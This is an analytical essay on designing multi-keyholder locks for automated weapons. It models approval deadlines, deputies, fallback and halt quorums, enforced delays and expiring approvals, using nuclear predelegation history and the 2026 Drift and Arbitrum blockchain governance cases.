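A deadline raises q1, the chance that a keyholder fails to approve a legitimate order in time, even when all nine keyholders are alive, loyal and willing. If the drones have to take off within half an hour, an approval that comes after an hour is as useless as none.

### How long nine people take to answer

Suppose each keyholder in the nine-keyholder example takes 20 minutes on average to receive, check and approve an order. Suppose also that response times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, in which many people answer quickly and a few take very long. With nine people still to answer, the first approval arrives after an average of 20 ÷ 9, or about 2.2 minutes. With eight left, the second takes another 20 ÷ 8, or 2.5 minutes. The ninth approval arrives an average of 20 minutes after the eighth. Adding the steps up to the last approval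 required gives the average wait for each quorum.

| Approvals needed | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 8 minutes |
| 5 | 15 minutes |
| 7 | 27 minutes |
| 8 | 37 minutes |
| 9 | 57 minutes |

The last two keyholders account for 30 of the 57 minutes.

The fifth approval takes 15 minutes on average, but if the government allows exactly 15 minutes, the lock is still shut 43% of the time. The chance that a keyholder has not answered after T minutes is e^(−T/20), which is q1 in Sah's formula. In the next table, q2 stays at 0.05 and β at 100.

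| Time allowed | q1 | Legitimate orders blocked by 5 of 9 | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.05 | 0.003% | 6 |
| 46 minutes | 0.10 | 0.089% | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 0.22 | 3.1% | 5 |
| 24 minutes | 0.30 | 9.9% | 4 |
| 15 minutes | 0.47 | 43% | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 0.61 | 75% | 4 |

Lowering k does little to make up for a short deadline. With a 24-minute deadline, going from 5 of 9 to 4 of 9 reduces the overall loss only from 10.2 to 9.0, because the smaller quorum passes about twenty times as many illegitimate orders. With a ten-minute deadline, the best k is still 4, and it blocks half of legitimate orders. A 3-of-9 lock would block fewer but would pass one illegitimate order in 120. A short deadline may also raise q2, since a keyholder with two minutes to read an order is unlikely to notice that it is forged.

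Nuclear planners had even less time. Missiles from Soviet submarines off the American coast could arrive in six minutes, according to President Reagan's memoirs, cited in *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014). In that time, the nine keyholders in the example would produce five approvals about once in 18 attempts.

Real response times will not follow the exponential curve exactly. Some keyholders will answer within minutes, and others will never answer because they are dead or cut off. If one in ten never answers, extra time cannot bring q1 below 0.10. Drills that record whether and when each person responds would help distinguish slow keyholders from unreachable ones.

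### Deputies and extra keyholders

The simplest remedy is to give each keyholder a deputy who can use the same key. Suppose deputies are as quick and as honest as keyholders, and each fails independently of the other. With 24 minutes to decide, the chance that neither answers is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. But plotters can get the key from either person, so q2 rises from 0.05 to almost 0.10. If k stays at 5, capture becomes about 24 times as likely. A government that appoints deputies should therefore also raise k.

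| Arrangement, with 24 minutes to decide | Legitimate orders blocked | Illegitimate orders passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 9.9% | 1 in 30,000 | 10.2 |
| 4 of 9 | 2.5% | 1 in 1,600 | 9.0 |
| 6 of 9, each with a deputy | 0.57% | 1 in 18,000 | 1.1 |
| 6 of 15, without deputies | 0.37% | 1 in 19,000 | 0.9 |

Fifteen keyholders do slightly better than nine keyholders with nine deputies, and need three fewer people. Both results assume that the people involved are independent of one another, but a deputy who works down the corridor from the keyholder may die in the same strike, and probably takes orders from the same minister.

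Succession causes a different problem, because people may disagree about who holds the key. The American line of succession runs from the vice president to the Speaker of the House, then the president pro tempore of the Senate, then the cabinet. Feaver and Geers consider this too slow for a nuclear war, and doubt that more than a handful of these officials would be ready to manage one. Passing military command down a separate list of officials would be quicker, but if communications with several of them failed and recovered, the country could have "multiple presidents".

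American leaders have improvised on this point. In March 1964 there was no vice president, so the Speaker of the House was next in line. But a military aide told a meeting of President Johnson and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that the power would pass to Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, if Johnson could not act. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, points out that this did not strictly follow the rules.

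A quorum lock can avoid part of this confusion by counting each key once, no matter who enters it. If successors receive new keys, the old ones must stop working at the same moment. Otherwise, if a keyholder who was presumed dead turns out to be alive, there are ten working keys instead of nine, which gives plotters an extra key to steal.

### Predelegation under Eisenhower

Another remedy is to approve the action before an emergency. This approval can be a standing permission, which applies at once, or predelegated authority, which usually takes effect only under a stated condition, such as an attack that cuts a commander off from the president.

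President Eisenhower authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, first for air defence in the mid-1950s and later in response to other attacks. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the triggers as missiles launched at the United States from a submarine, an attack on a major American force, a major assault on an area abroad that such a force occupied, or a nuclear attack on the country itself. Apart from the word "missiles", the instructions did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Soviet-bloc armies overran American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

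The draft quoted in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons without a presidential decision if they could not obtain one, or if they judged that there was no time to do so. The second condition is looser because it depends on the commander's own judgment of urgency and can be met even when the president is still reachable.

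Eisenhower tried to keep the authority narrow. He wanted only six or seven senior commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them. According to the National Security Archive, he also did not want commanders to pass the authority to subordinates without specific presidential approval. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the order to the head of Strategic Air Command, the authority lasted only until someone could reach the president or a successor. Each commander also had to make sure it was not "assumed through accident or misinformation".

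Loss of contact also counted as evidence of war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, parts of which are still secret, required the commander to identify every possible means of communication in advance. The commander could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred only after establishing that communication was impossible. The safeguard against starting a war therefore depended partly on the quality of the telephone and radio links to Washington.

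By 1964 the instructions distinguished between actions by how much harm a mistake would do. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, listed four situations in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). Two were defensive, stopping a nuclear attack from the air or space and stopping an imminent missile attack from the sea. In these two situations, commanders could act without the president if waiting for him would make it impossible to prevent the attack, but only against military targets in the air or at sea.

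The other two situations were retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States and a response to a major assault on American forces at sea or abroad. In both, commanders had to make every effort to contact the president, but those under assault did not have to lose their forces while trying. They could strike the Soviet Union in retaliation for a nuclear attack, but could respond to an assault only by striking the attacking forces.

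### What predelegation did to the lock

Feaver and Geers call predelegation "essentially free" compared with building communications that could survive every conceivable attack. Predelegation also keeps the response legal, because the president has already authorised it.

Its weakness is that a commander who may have to act alone needs the means to do so. Feaver and Geers point out that such a commander must be able to make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down the chain. The number of approvals required, k, therefore falls to one when the commander receives the codes. The conditions for acting alone are only instructions, and a commander who ignores them can still fire.

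Some officers interpreted the conditions broadly. Curtis LeMay, who headed Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet planes on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. The instructions that Eisenhower later approved contained no trigger that broad. According to *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, Daniel Ellsberg, the former defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, said that in 1960 he met a major in South Korea who felt able to order his twelve planes into action, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb. One officer's belief is weak evidence about the rules, but it suggests that Eisenhower's worry about subordinates was reasonable.

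Predelegation also continued after the people who had approved it left office. Blair writes that President Kennedy's advisers thought Eisenhower's arrangements were likely to lead to an unauthorised launch. Kennedy neither signed new letters of authority nor revoked the old ones, because he feared overruling a revered general. Thomas Power, who succeeded LeMay and commanded the strategic forces during the Cuban missile crisis, had no doubt that he still held the authority.

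The planned response could become dangerous too. By 1968, if the president died or disappeared during an attack, the standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, whichever had attacked. Burr adds that this applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental. According to the *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), the defense secretary, Clark Clifford, proposed allowing a limited response against one country and answering a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." President Johnson approved the changes the next day, about four and a half years after approving the previous version.

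Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held launch authority at some time between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. They add that the government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of that authority in 1976. Blair (1993) thought versions of this arrangement survived until at least the mid-1980s and presumably beyond. The public does not know whether any remain.

For automated force, designers could improve on this record by building the conditions into the lock. A predelegated key could stay inactive until the lock has lost contact with most of the keyholders, cover only certain weapons and areas, and stop working when contact returns. The commander then could not act early, but the arrangement's safety would depend on the mechanism that detects the loss of contact.

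### Quorums that shrink

A fallback quorum is a smaller k that applies after a set time or a loss of contact. American land-based missiles have one. Five crews of two officers control a squadron of fifty Minuteman missiles. According to Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, one crew's vote to launch starts a timer of at least thirty minutes. When it runs out, all fifty missiles launch unless a surviving crew has vetoed the vote, so one crew's vote is enough if the other four crews are dead.

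The veto is essential. Suppose a 5-of-9 lock dropped to 3 of 9 after an hour, with no veto. Plotters with three keys could wait out the hour, so the lock would be no safer against them than a 3-of-9 lock. Plotters would succeed in one attempt in 120, about 250 times as often as against the original lock.

Suppose the other keyholders have 24 minutes to object, and each loyal one has a 0.70 probability of doing so in time. Plotters with exactly three keys then succeed only if all six others fail to object, which has a probability of 0.30⁶, or about 1 in 1,400. Plotters with five or more keys can still open the lock at once, so overall the lock passes about one illegitimate order in 25,000, slightly more than the plain 5-of-9 lock's one in 30,000. But if the plotters cut the other keyholders' communications, nobody can object, and the rate returns to 1 in 120. A veto also lets any one keyholder,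 including an enemy agent, block the fallback.

A quorum that shrinks with the number of reachable keyholders has the same weakness. If the rule requires a majority of those still in contact, plotters who isolate six of the nine keyholders need only two of the remaining three. Isolating keyholders can help block an order under either kind of quorum, but it helps plotters capture the lock only if the quorum shrinks, and isolating people is usually easier than corrupting them.

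### The Soviet dead hand

Soviet leaders refused to predelegate, which Blair attributes to a political culture of centralised control. Instead, they dug deep command bunkers and built a system called Perimeter, or the "dead hand", which would allow retaliation even if a strike killed them.

Blair describes the system as automating retaliation, but other accounts put people at the last step. According to the blog Daily Kos (2009), three or four duty officers in a buried concrete globe had a checklist for confirming that the system was switched on, that all communication with the Kremlin and the commanders had stopped, and that there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three conditions were met, they could launch command rockets, which would launch the larger missiles. The Soviets also planned a version without the officers, but rejected it as too risky.

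An interview on KPBS (2009), a public radio station, gives a similar sequence. The system first looked for signs of a nuclear explosion and then tried to reach the defence ministry. If anyone answered, it shut itself off. Otherwise, the ability to launch passed to a junior officer in the bunker. These are second-hand descriptions of a secret system, so the details are uncertain.

Blair noted in 1993 that American commanders held predelegated authority under much the same conditions: lost communications and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. But the American commanders could physically launch all along and promised to wait for those conditions. If the KPBS account is right, the Soviet officers received the ability to launch only once the conditions were met, so a disloyal officer had less to misuse in peacetime.

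In a fully automatic version, k would be zero as soon as the conditions held. Anyone who could fool the sensors could trigger the release of the weapons, and no human would be there to notice something odd, as Petrov did in 1983. An automatic release for drones would have the same flaws.

Keeping a fallback secret can also weaken deterrence. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who visited the bunkers, thought it stupid to hide the dead hand because it could deter only an adversary who knew about it (West Hawaii Today, 2012). But Feaver and Geers warn that revealing too much about predelegation helps an enemy work out how to defeat it. Plotters can also learn from a published trigger what they need to fake.

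### Faking or causing the trigger

Every fallback makes it easier to use force once some condition holds, so anyone who can create or fake that condition can exploit it. Plotters can jam radios, cut cables, feed false data to sensors or kill keyholders. Many coups begin by arresting the leaders and seizing the communications. A lock that measures only contact cannot distinguish this from a foreign strike on the capital, so a fallback meant for the strike would help the coup.

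Accidental triggers may be rare in peacetime. Hayes quotes General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying in March 2019 that he had not once lost connectivity with the nuclear force in 27 months. But if outages strike at random, an average of one every nine months would still produce a clean record of that length about 5% of the time. The record also doesn't show how often someone could cause an outage on purpose.

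A fallback to a smaller quorum needs a trigger that plotters can rarely set off. Suppose contact fails during 5% of legitimate orders, and each keyholder then misses the deadline with probability 0.60. When contact fails, a 5-of-9 lock blocks 73% of legitimate orders, while a 3-of-9 fallback blocks 23%. On the scale where a lock that never opens scores 100, the fallback saves 50 points on those orders, or 2.5 points overall. But plotters who can cause the loss of contact also face a 3-of-9 lock. If they could always cause it, the fallback would add 83 points at β = 100. The fallback therefore does more harm than good if plotters can cause the loss of contact in more than about 3% of their attempts.

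Requiring several kinds of evidence helps if one attacker cannot fake them all. The Soviet checklist combined silence with seismic signs of nuclear explosions, which plotters would find very hard to imitate. Automated force has no equally distinctive signal, because a conventional strike on a ministry looks much like a bomb planted by plotters, and a cyberattack may leave no physical trace. The fallback should therefore unlock less than the full quorum does. Three keyholders might be able to release drones against an army crossing the border but not against anyone in the capital. The 1964 American instructions similarly let a commander under attack abroad hit the attackers but not the Soviet Union itself.

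### Delegating early in a crisis

A government also has to decide when a fallback should become available. In *Beyond the Rubicon*, Arceneaux (2019) argues that every nuclear state must eventually give the people who operate its weapons the ability to fire them, so the useful question is when. Drawing on archives and interviews from India, Pakistan and South Africa, Arceneaux traces the timing to whether the state faces an enemy with stronger conventional forces, whether the regime is threatened at home and how independent the armed forces are.

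In a later essay on crises, Arceneaux finds that states that delegate early create more risk of unintended escalation than states that wait. Lower commanders gain the ability to fire when information is worst. An opponent may also see the preparations, mistake them for the start of an attack and strike first. He includes Russia and North Korea among the states that delegate early, and says China has historically kept central control until late in a crisis.

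This argument is based on how the systems work. No nuclear war has tested it, and evidence about North Korea's arrangements is thin. Arceneaux also accepts that if a state delegates late, a first strike may leave it unable to respond. The mechanism would apply to drones if a neighbour could see them being armed and dispersed. A fallback that starts only after an attack has cut contact gives the neighbour less to misread than one that starts when tension rises.

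### Making the force able to wait

Building a force that can survive an attack and respond later extends the deadline, which the remedies so far leave fixed. In the nine-keyholder example, having an hour to decide instead of 24 minutes reduces q1 from 0.30 to 0.05 and raises the best quorum to 6 of 9. That quorum blocks 0.06% of legitimate orders and passes one illegitimate order in 870,000. The total expected loss is 0.07, compared with 0.9 for fifteen keyholders and 24 minutes.

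James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD, proposes something similar for nuclear weapons. At present, a president who receives warning of an attack has minutes to choose between firing at once and doing nothing. The president may fail to respond to a real attack or respond to a false warning, and nobody can recall a missile. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, would also let the president order a response that begins a few hours later, using submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles. The president cancels the order if the warning proves false, but the response goes ahead if the attack is real and kills the president.

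(An enforced delay, which the next section covers, also leaves time to cancel, but it applies to every order as a protection against capture.)

Winnefeld sees only one way for the plan to go badly wrong, which is for a false warning to coincide with a presidential order and the loss of either the command system or a president with no successor at hand. He calls the odds minuscule, which is fair if these events are unrelated accidents. But the delayed order is itself a fallback, triggered when no recall arrives, and an attacker could set it off by faking the warning, waiting for the order and then cutting the president off before the recall.

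Davis (2019), a former Pentagon official, suggests in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* that planners assume a response to a surprise nuclear attack could wait many hours. Predelegation would then be unnecessary except as an option under high alert, and passing authority down through several levels would be an option only during a war. Davis offers these as ideas for discussion and says a full study might change his mind.

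Officials have argued for waiting since the early missile age. According to the National Security Archive (2019), early government analysts valued bombers because commanders could recall them, and thought it essential not to launch missiles on a false warning. Being able to wait can be expensive, though. A witness recalled McNamara saying that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary and Kennedy was president, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to make sure enough survived.

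A quorum requirement may also fail if the keyholders are easier to destroy than the weapons. Blair argues that neither superpower could risk absorbing a first strike, because a small number of warheads could kill the leaders or cut them off from their forces. Davis disagrees in part, citing a mid-1980s assessment that the United States could still have retaliated massively, though perhaps less coherently. In either case, surviving weapons are of little use unless enough keyholders also survive and can be reached.

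In the 1990s, Blair writes, Pentagon investigators found that hackers could take over a radio transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an order that arrived unexpectedly. The crews had time to check because their submarines were hard to find. The Air Force did not make the same change for Minuteman crews, because they could lose their missiles if they delayed during a surprise attack.

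### Which uses of automated force could wait

Bundy's summary suggests two tests for drones and robots, which are whether delay alone would defeat the purpose and how much harm a mistaken use would do. Intercepting an incoming missile cannot wait and endangers few people, which supports letting interceptors act without quorum approval. A counterattack deep inside another country can usually wait for hours or days if enough drones survive, and a mistake could start a war. Such a counterattack should require the full quorum, and a loss of contact should not trigger any fallback.

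Resisting an invasion falls between these cases. An armoured column moving at 30 kilometres an hour gains 18 kilometres during the extra 36 minutes in the example. A large country with troops, mines and obstacles at the border may accept that loss for a safer lock, while a small one may lose its capital. The small country therefore has more reason to approve in advance a defence limited to military vehicles in a border zone.

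Drones are easier to scatter and hide than missile silos, which should help a force wait for approvals. But every extra depot is another place for plotters to steal from, and the keyholders need communication links to all of them.

Stopping a coup is harder to classify than most domestic police work, which can wait or be done by people, because a coup may succeed within hours if nobody resists. A fallback that let fewer keyholders quickly approve domestic use would be the plotters' best target, since they could claim to be defending the constitution. More deputies and well-protected communications would help loyal keyholders reach the full quorum sooner, without letting a smaller group act alone.

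## Limiting capture by delay, expiry and separate quorums

A higher k slows every order the lock controls, including urgent ones. A government can get some of the same protection from safeguards that apply only when a delay is acceptable. It can make orders wait before they take effect, let approvals expire, give a small group the power to stop an operation, and require more keys for the most dangerous acts.

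### Enforced delay

With an enforced delay, once an order is approved, the lock notifies all nine keyholders and starts a clock. The order takes effect when the time runs out, unless enough keyholders cancel it first.

Suppose plotters have obtained five of the nine keys, and any two holders can cancel. The four loyal holders each take 20 minutes on average to respond, as in the earlier example on deadlines. At least two of the four cancel in time in 92% of cases with a 24-minute delay, and in 99.95% with an hour's delay.

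The second figure is too optimistic to rely on, because it assumes that the notice reaches all four and that each recognises the order as illegitimate. Plotters will try to cut them off or give them a plausible cover story. The clock could be set to run only while most keyholders confirm receiving the notice, but then an enemy could block a legitimate order by jamming their telephones.

The delay also holds up legitimate orders. The armoured column in the earlier example would cover 720 kilometres in a day, so many countries would lose the war if they had to wait 24 hours to defend their borders. Public notice would warn the enemy, so for operations abroad it makes more sense to notify only the keyholders and perhaps a court. For slower acts, such as changing the AI model or the list of keyholders, publishing the order lets journalists, opposition parties and engineers check it for problems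 too.

### The Drift theft

The theft from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, shows what can happen without a delay. A five-member council controlled the platform's most powerful settings. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), any two members could change them with immediate effect.

By 23 March 2026, at least two members had signed approvals that would not expire, apparently without understanding what they were approving. On 27 March, Drift carried out a planned change of council, which voided those approvals. Four of the five members were new (Hypernative, *The Drift Exploit*, 2026). By 30 March, the attackers had again obtained the two approvals they needed. On 1 April, at about 16:05 UTC, they used both, moments apart, to take over the platform's administration, then lifted its withdrawal limits and began to empty it.

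An early report by Garcia (2026) put the loss at $280 million. BlockSec estimated $285 million, and Drift (2026) later counted $295 million.

Sources also disagree about how fast the money left. BlockSec and *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (TRM Labs, 2026) both describe 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes. Hypernative says only about $17.5 million left in the first 12 minutes and the rest over roughly two and a half hours. The longer timeline fits other records better. *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* (c4lvin, 2026) reports that the attackers' administrator key was still active at 18:05, and Drift did not shut the platform down until 18:31. If Hypernative is right, someone with the power to halt withdrawals could have saved most of the money by acting within 15 minutes.

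c4lvin recommends a delay of at least 48 hours for changes of this kind. The takeover would then have taken effect on 3 April instead of 1 April. The attackers had two signatures but no allies on the council, as far as the published accounts show, so all five members would have had reason to cancel the order once they understood it.

A delay would not have stopped the two members from signing, and it would have helped only if somebody had noticed the pending order. A queued change of administrator is much less conspicuous than hundreds of millions of dollars leaving, and Drift took about two hours to warn its users even of that. Hypernative argues that automatic monitoring would have raised an alert within seconds. It sells such monitoring, but its basic point is sound, because the order would have been visible on a public ledger. The council's zero delay was also visible there for five days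 before the theft.

It is not clear whether Drift had a delay before 27 March. TRM Labs says the change of council removed one, while BlockSec says only that the delay was zero at the time of the attack. If TRM Labs is right, the old delay gave little protection, because Drift could switch it off during a routine change. A lock should make anyone shortening its delay wait out the existing delay first.

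A delay did work elsewhere, when a bridge that moves funds between blockchains held two of the stolen transfers until late July. The two transfers were worth roughly $5 million at Drift's prices, or less than 2% of the loss.

This evidence applies best to slow administrative acts. The attackers changed who ran the platform and how much could leave it, which is more like replacing keyholders or loading a new model than ordering a strike. Drift would have lost very little by waiting two days for such a change, whereas a country under attack could lose its capital city in that time. Stolen money is also easier to recover or replace than lives. Drift can trace most of the stolen funds, and its partners have committed up to $147.5 million to support its relaunch and repay users, but the victims of a massacre cannot be repaid. A delay before the act is therefore more valuable for weapons than for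 money, wherever a government can safely wait. Still, Drift is a single case that analysts studied because its safeguards failed, so it cannot show how often people catch a bad order during a delay.

### Approvals that expire

A single keyholder's approval can expire, as a standing permission can, if the quorum is not completed in time. This gives plotters less time to collect the other approvals.

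Suppose plotters have a 1% chance each day of tricking any given keyholder into approving an illegitimate order. If approvals never expire, the plotters have an 80% chance of collecting at least five of the nine approvals within 100 days. If approvals last one day, they need five on the same day, and their chance of getting them on any of the 100 days is about 1 in 800,000. These figures hold only if keyholders are fooled independently, and expiry would not stop a forged order that fooled all nine at once.

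Approvals that expire too soon block legitimate orders. The table shows how often four more approvals arrive before the first one lapses when keyholders take 20 minutes on average to approve.

| Lifetime of each approval | Chance of reaching 5 of 9 at the first try |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.4% |
| 15 minutes | 70% |
| 30 minutes | 98% |
| 60 minutes | Over 99.99% |

Solana transactions normally expire after about two minutes. Anza's *Durable Transaction Nonces* explains that this was too short for some users, such as companies that keep keys offline for safety. Solana's designers let these users sign approvals that never expire, and the Drift attackers later used this feature. A lifetime of a few hours would have suited many slow signers without letting anyone keep a valid signature for days.

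Under the normal two-minute limit, the attackers would have needed both council members to sign at almost the same time, just before the attack. That is harder but still possible with a 2-of-5 rule. Expiry protects a larger quorum much more, because the attackers have to coordinate more people at once.

Keyholders should also be able to withdraw their approvals. BlockSec notes that a member who had signed one of the non-expiring approvals could revoke it alone only if he or she controlled the account that kept it valid. A weapons lock could let any keyholder withdraw until the order takes effect.

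Removing a feature like durable nonces is harder than leaving it out at the start. Drift has disabled durable nonces for its own signers. A November 2026 proposal would end them across Solana, but no earlier than 5 May 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Solana Draft Would End Durable Nonces No Earlier Than May 5, 2027* (2026). Custodians and others who sign offline would have to change how they work.

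### Approvals tied to one exact order

A keyholder who signs a general permission to "use the fleet" has to trust whoever fills in the details. A digital signature can instead cover the whole order, including the drones, the area, the permitted targets, the start and end times and the fingerprint of the AI model. If anyone changes a single character, the signature no longer matches. The order should also carry a single-use number, so that nobody can submit it again later. It should include the version of the keyholder list too, so that approvals lapse when the list's membership changes, as they did at Drift on 27 March.

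Tying an approval to an exact order protects against later changes to the order, but not against a keyholder who never reads it or whose screen shows something else. In the Drift theft, the signatures were tied to exact orders, but the attackers had written those orders, and the two members who signed misunderstood that they were approving a transfer of control. One of Drift's conditions for relaunch is that signers check the content of what they sign on dedicated devices, outside the main signing program. For weapons, each keyholder could read the order on a second device from a different manufacturer and confirm its purpose with a person who did not write it.

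Exact orders go out of date in an emergency. If keyholders approve an attack on a column in one valley and the column moves into the next, the commander needs five new approvals, which take 15 minutes on average in the example. Keyholders can allow for this by approving a wider area for a shorter time, though that leaves more decisions to the commander.

### A separate quorum to halt

A halt quorum is a number of keyholders who can stop an operation but can't start one. It can be smaller than k, so that a few people who see something wrong can stop the operation without persuading a majority.

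Suppose any two of nine holders can halt the force, and each wrongly tries to halt a legitimate operation with probability 0.05, through panic, deception or bad faith. The chance that nobody tries is 0.95⁹, or 63.0%, and the chance that exactly one holder tries is 9 × 0.05 × 0.95⁸, or 29.9%. In the remaining 7.1% of cases, at least two try and the operation stops. If a halt requires three holders, the operation continues in the 6.3% of cases where exactly two try, so the chance of a wrongful halt falls to about 0.8%.

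The next table compares these errors with the protection gained by accepting them, assuming that each loyal keyholder has a 0.70 probability of halting a misused force in time. The third column covers a commander who abuses a standing permission while all nine keyholders are loyal. The last column covers plotters who hold five keys, leaving four loyal keyholders.

| Holders needed to halt | Legitimate operations stopped | Commander's misuse stopped | Plotters with five keys stopped |
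|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Over 99.99% | 99% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 99.96% | 92% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 65% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 97% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 90% | 0% |

A halt quorum of three or four works very well against a commander who abuses a standing permission, the case where an ordinary quorum is weakest.

Against plotters who have captured the lock, raising k works better than adding a halt. At a stakes ratio of 100, adding a two-holder halt to the 5-of-9 lock raises the total loss from 0.42 to 7.2, because it stops so many legitimate operations. At a ratio of 10,000, the halt lowers the loss from 33 to 10, but a 6-of-9 lock without a halt lowers it to 2.0.

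The rule that the two protections add up to n + 1 also applies to a halt quorum. If any two of nine holders can halt an operation, plotters who want to keep it going must control eight, while an enemy who wants to stop it needs only two. The numbers are the same for an 8-of-9 lock, but there absent holders count against an order, whereas a halt requires holders to object. Under a halt quorum, a missile that kills three keyholders therefore does not ground the fleet, but plotters can keep a captured fleet flying by cutting off the loyal holders.

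A small halt quorum lets a small group disarm the country. If the quorum is two, an invader who controls two keyholders could switch off the drones as its army crosses the border. In the earlier example with prices from 1 to 9, the two cheapest holders cost 3, the three cheapest 6 and the four cheapest 10. An enemy with 8 to spend could buy a halt unless the quorum was at least four.

A halt that lapses after 30 minutes limits this harm, provided the same holders cannot repeat it. The column would advance 15 kilometres unopposed instead of continuing indefinitely. But plotters with five keys could also wait for the halt to lapse. A reasonable compromise is to make halts short at the border and lasting inside the country, where capture is the greater danger. Interceptors that can hit only incoming missiles should be exempt from halts.

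Some online organisations already have bodies that can only stop things. ENS, which runs a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, has a security council that acts in emergencies, such as when attackers have won a vote to take ENS's money. The council can't propose or amend anything, and its authority expires. The proposal to create it suggested a 4-of-8 rule, because a higher threshold makes coordination harder and a lower one makes the council easier to compromise (ENS). Someone who captured such a council could not use it to spend the organisation's money. The power to stop is more dangerous when it applies to weapons, because a country can be conquered while its defences are off.

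### More keys for domestic use and for changing the lock

Acts that can wait can also have a higher k without blocking many legitimate ones. If keyholders have two weeks to consider a change to their own list, perhaps only 2% will fail to answer in time, instead of 10%. At a stakes ratio of 10,000, Sah's formula then gives a best quorum of 7 of 9. That quorum blocks 0.06% of legitimate changes and passes one illegitimate change in 39 million.

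However, a high quorum for changing the list can leave members unable to replace those they lose. If a change needs seven of nine approvals and three members die together, the other six cannot replace them. A second body therefore needs a way to fill empty places. Parliament, for example, could appoint replacements by a large majority, with a month's public notice.

Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, combines several of these rules. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* allows nine of the twelve members of the network's Security Council to change its software. In an emergency the change takes effect at once. Otherwise it waits at least eleven days, plus a period in which others can challenge it. Members must also wait to replace their own signing keys, which gives everyone time to notice if a thief has made the request.

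Arbitrum's token holders can overrule or abolish the council by vote. A vote to change the constitution needs participation from half of the votes that holders have assigned to delegates and takes at least 42 days, compared with 40% and at least 27 days for a vote on spending. Both participation requirements are subject to fixed limits.

The constitution also recommends that no more than three council members come from one organisation. Blocking a decision takes four members, so three from the same organisation cannot do it alone.

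Arbitrum once let the council make routine changes with seven signatures. The proposal to raise the number to nine, described in an audit by ChainSecurity, followed stricter requirements from L2BEAT, a group that rates such networks (Tally). Routine and emergency changes now need the same number of signatures and differ only in their delay.

Among uses of weapons, use inside the country is the hardest to place in such a scheme because it can be both urgent and dangerous. At a stakes ratio of 10,000, the best quorum is still 6 of 9 if the keyholders have only 24 minutes, but it then blocks 27% of legitimate orders. Human troops and police must handle those cases.

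The drones also have to determine which side of the border they are on. If they rely on satellite signals, someone who can fake those signals could make a domestic attack look like a foreign one and get it approved by the lower quorum.

### Who declares an emergency

A government could go further and set k by type of emergency, with perhaps three keys for an invasion and six for everything else. Unlike a fallback quorum, which starts when time runs out or contact fails, this rule depends on somebody's judgement that an invasion is under way. Whoever makes that judgement can lower the quorum from six to three, which gives them more power than any keyholder.

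Suppose keyholders have 24 minutes, so that each misses a legitimate order with probability 0.30. The officials who declare an invasion hold no keys and are on duty around the clock. Each fails to confirm a real invasion with probability 0.10 and confirms a false one with probability 0.05. If they do not confirm the invasion, the lock still opens with six keys.

| Rule | Legitimate orders blocked | Illegitimate orders passed | Total cost, β = 100 | Total cost, β = 10,000 |
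|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 of 9 | 9.9% | 1 in 30,000 | 10.2 | 43 |
| Always 6 of 9 | 27% | 1 in 870,000 | 27 | 28 |
| 3 of 9 if one official declares an invasion, otherwise 6 of 9 | 3.1% | 1 in 2,400 | 7.3 | 422 |
| 3 of 9 if two of three officials declare an invasion, otherwise 6 of 9 | 1.2% | 1 in 16,000 | 1.8 | 63 |

A separate quorum of officials does well at a stakes ratio of 100, though the 6-of-15 lock from the previous section does better, at 0.9. At a ratio of 10,000, where the greater fear is a coup, both emergency rules are worse than keeping k at 6, and relying on one official is worse than having no usable fleet. A lower k for emergencies is therefore defensible at the border, but it should never apply to domestic use.

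Letting the keyholders classify the emergency does not solve the problem. If five of the nine must agree that an invasion has begun, opening the lock takes five people, even though the rule for invasions is three. If only three must agree, three plotters can declare an invasion and open the lock.

The classifiers should be people who gain nothing from a false alarm and have their own sources of evidence. Radar officers from two services and a judge might be suitable, as long as the president can't dismiss them on the day they decide. A minister who wants to use the drones should not be among them.

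Arbitrum's council decides for itself whether there is an emergency. In April 2026 it used its emergency power to freeze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, after a theft from another project, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). It briefly changed the network's software so that it could move the thief's funds without the thief's signature. If the council had waited eleven days, the money would probably have been gone.

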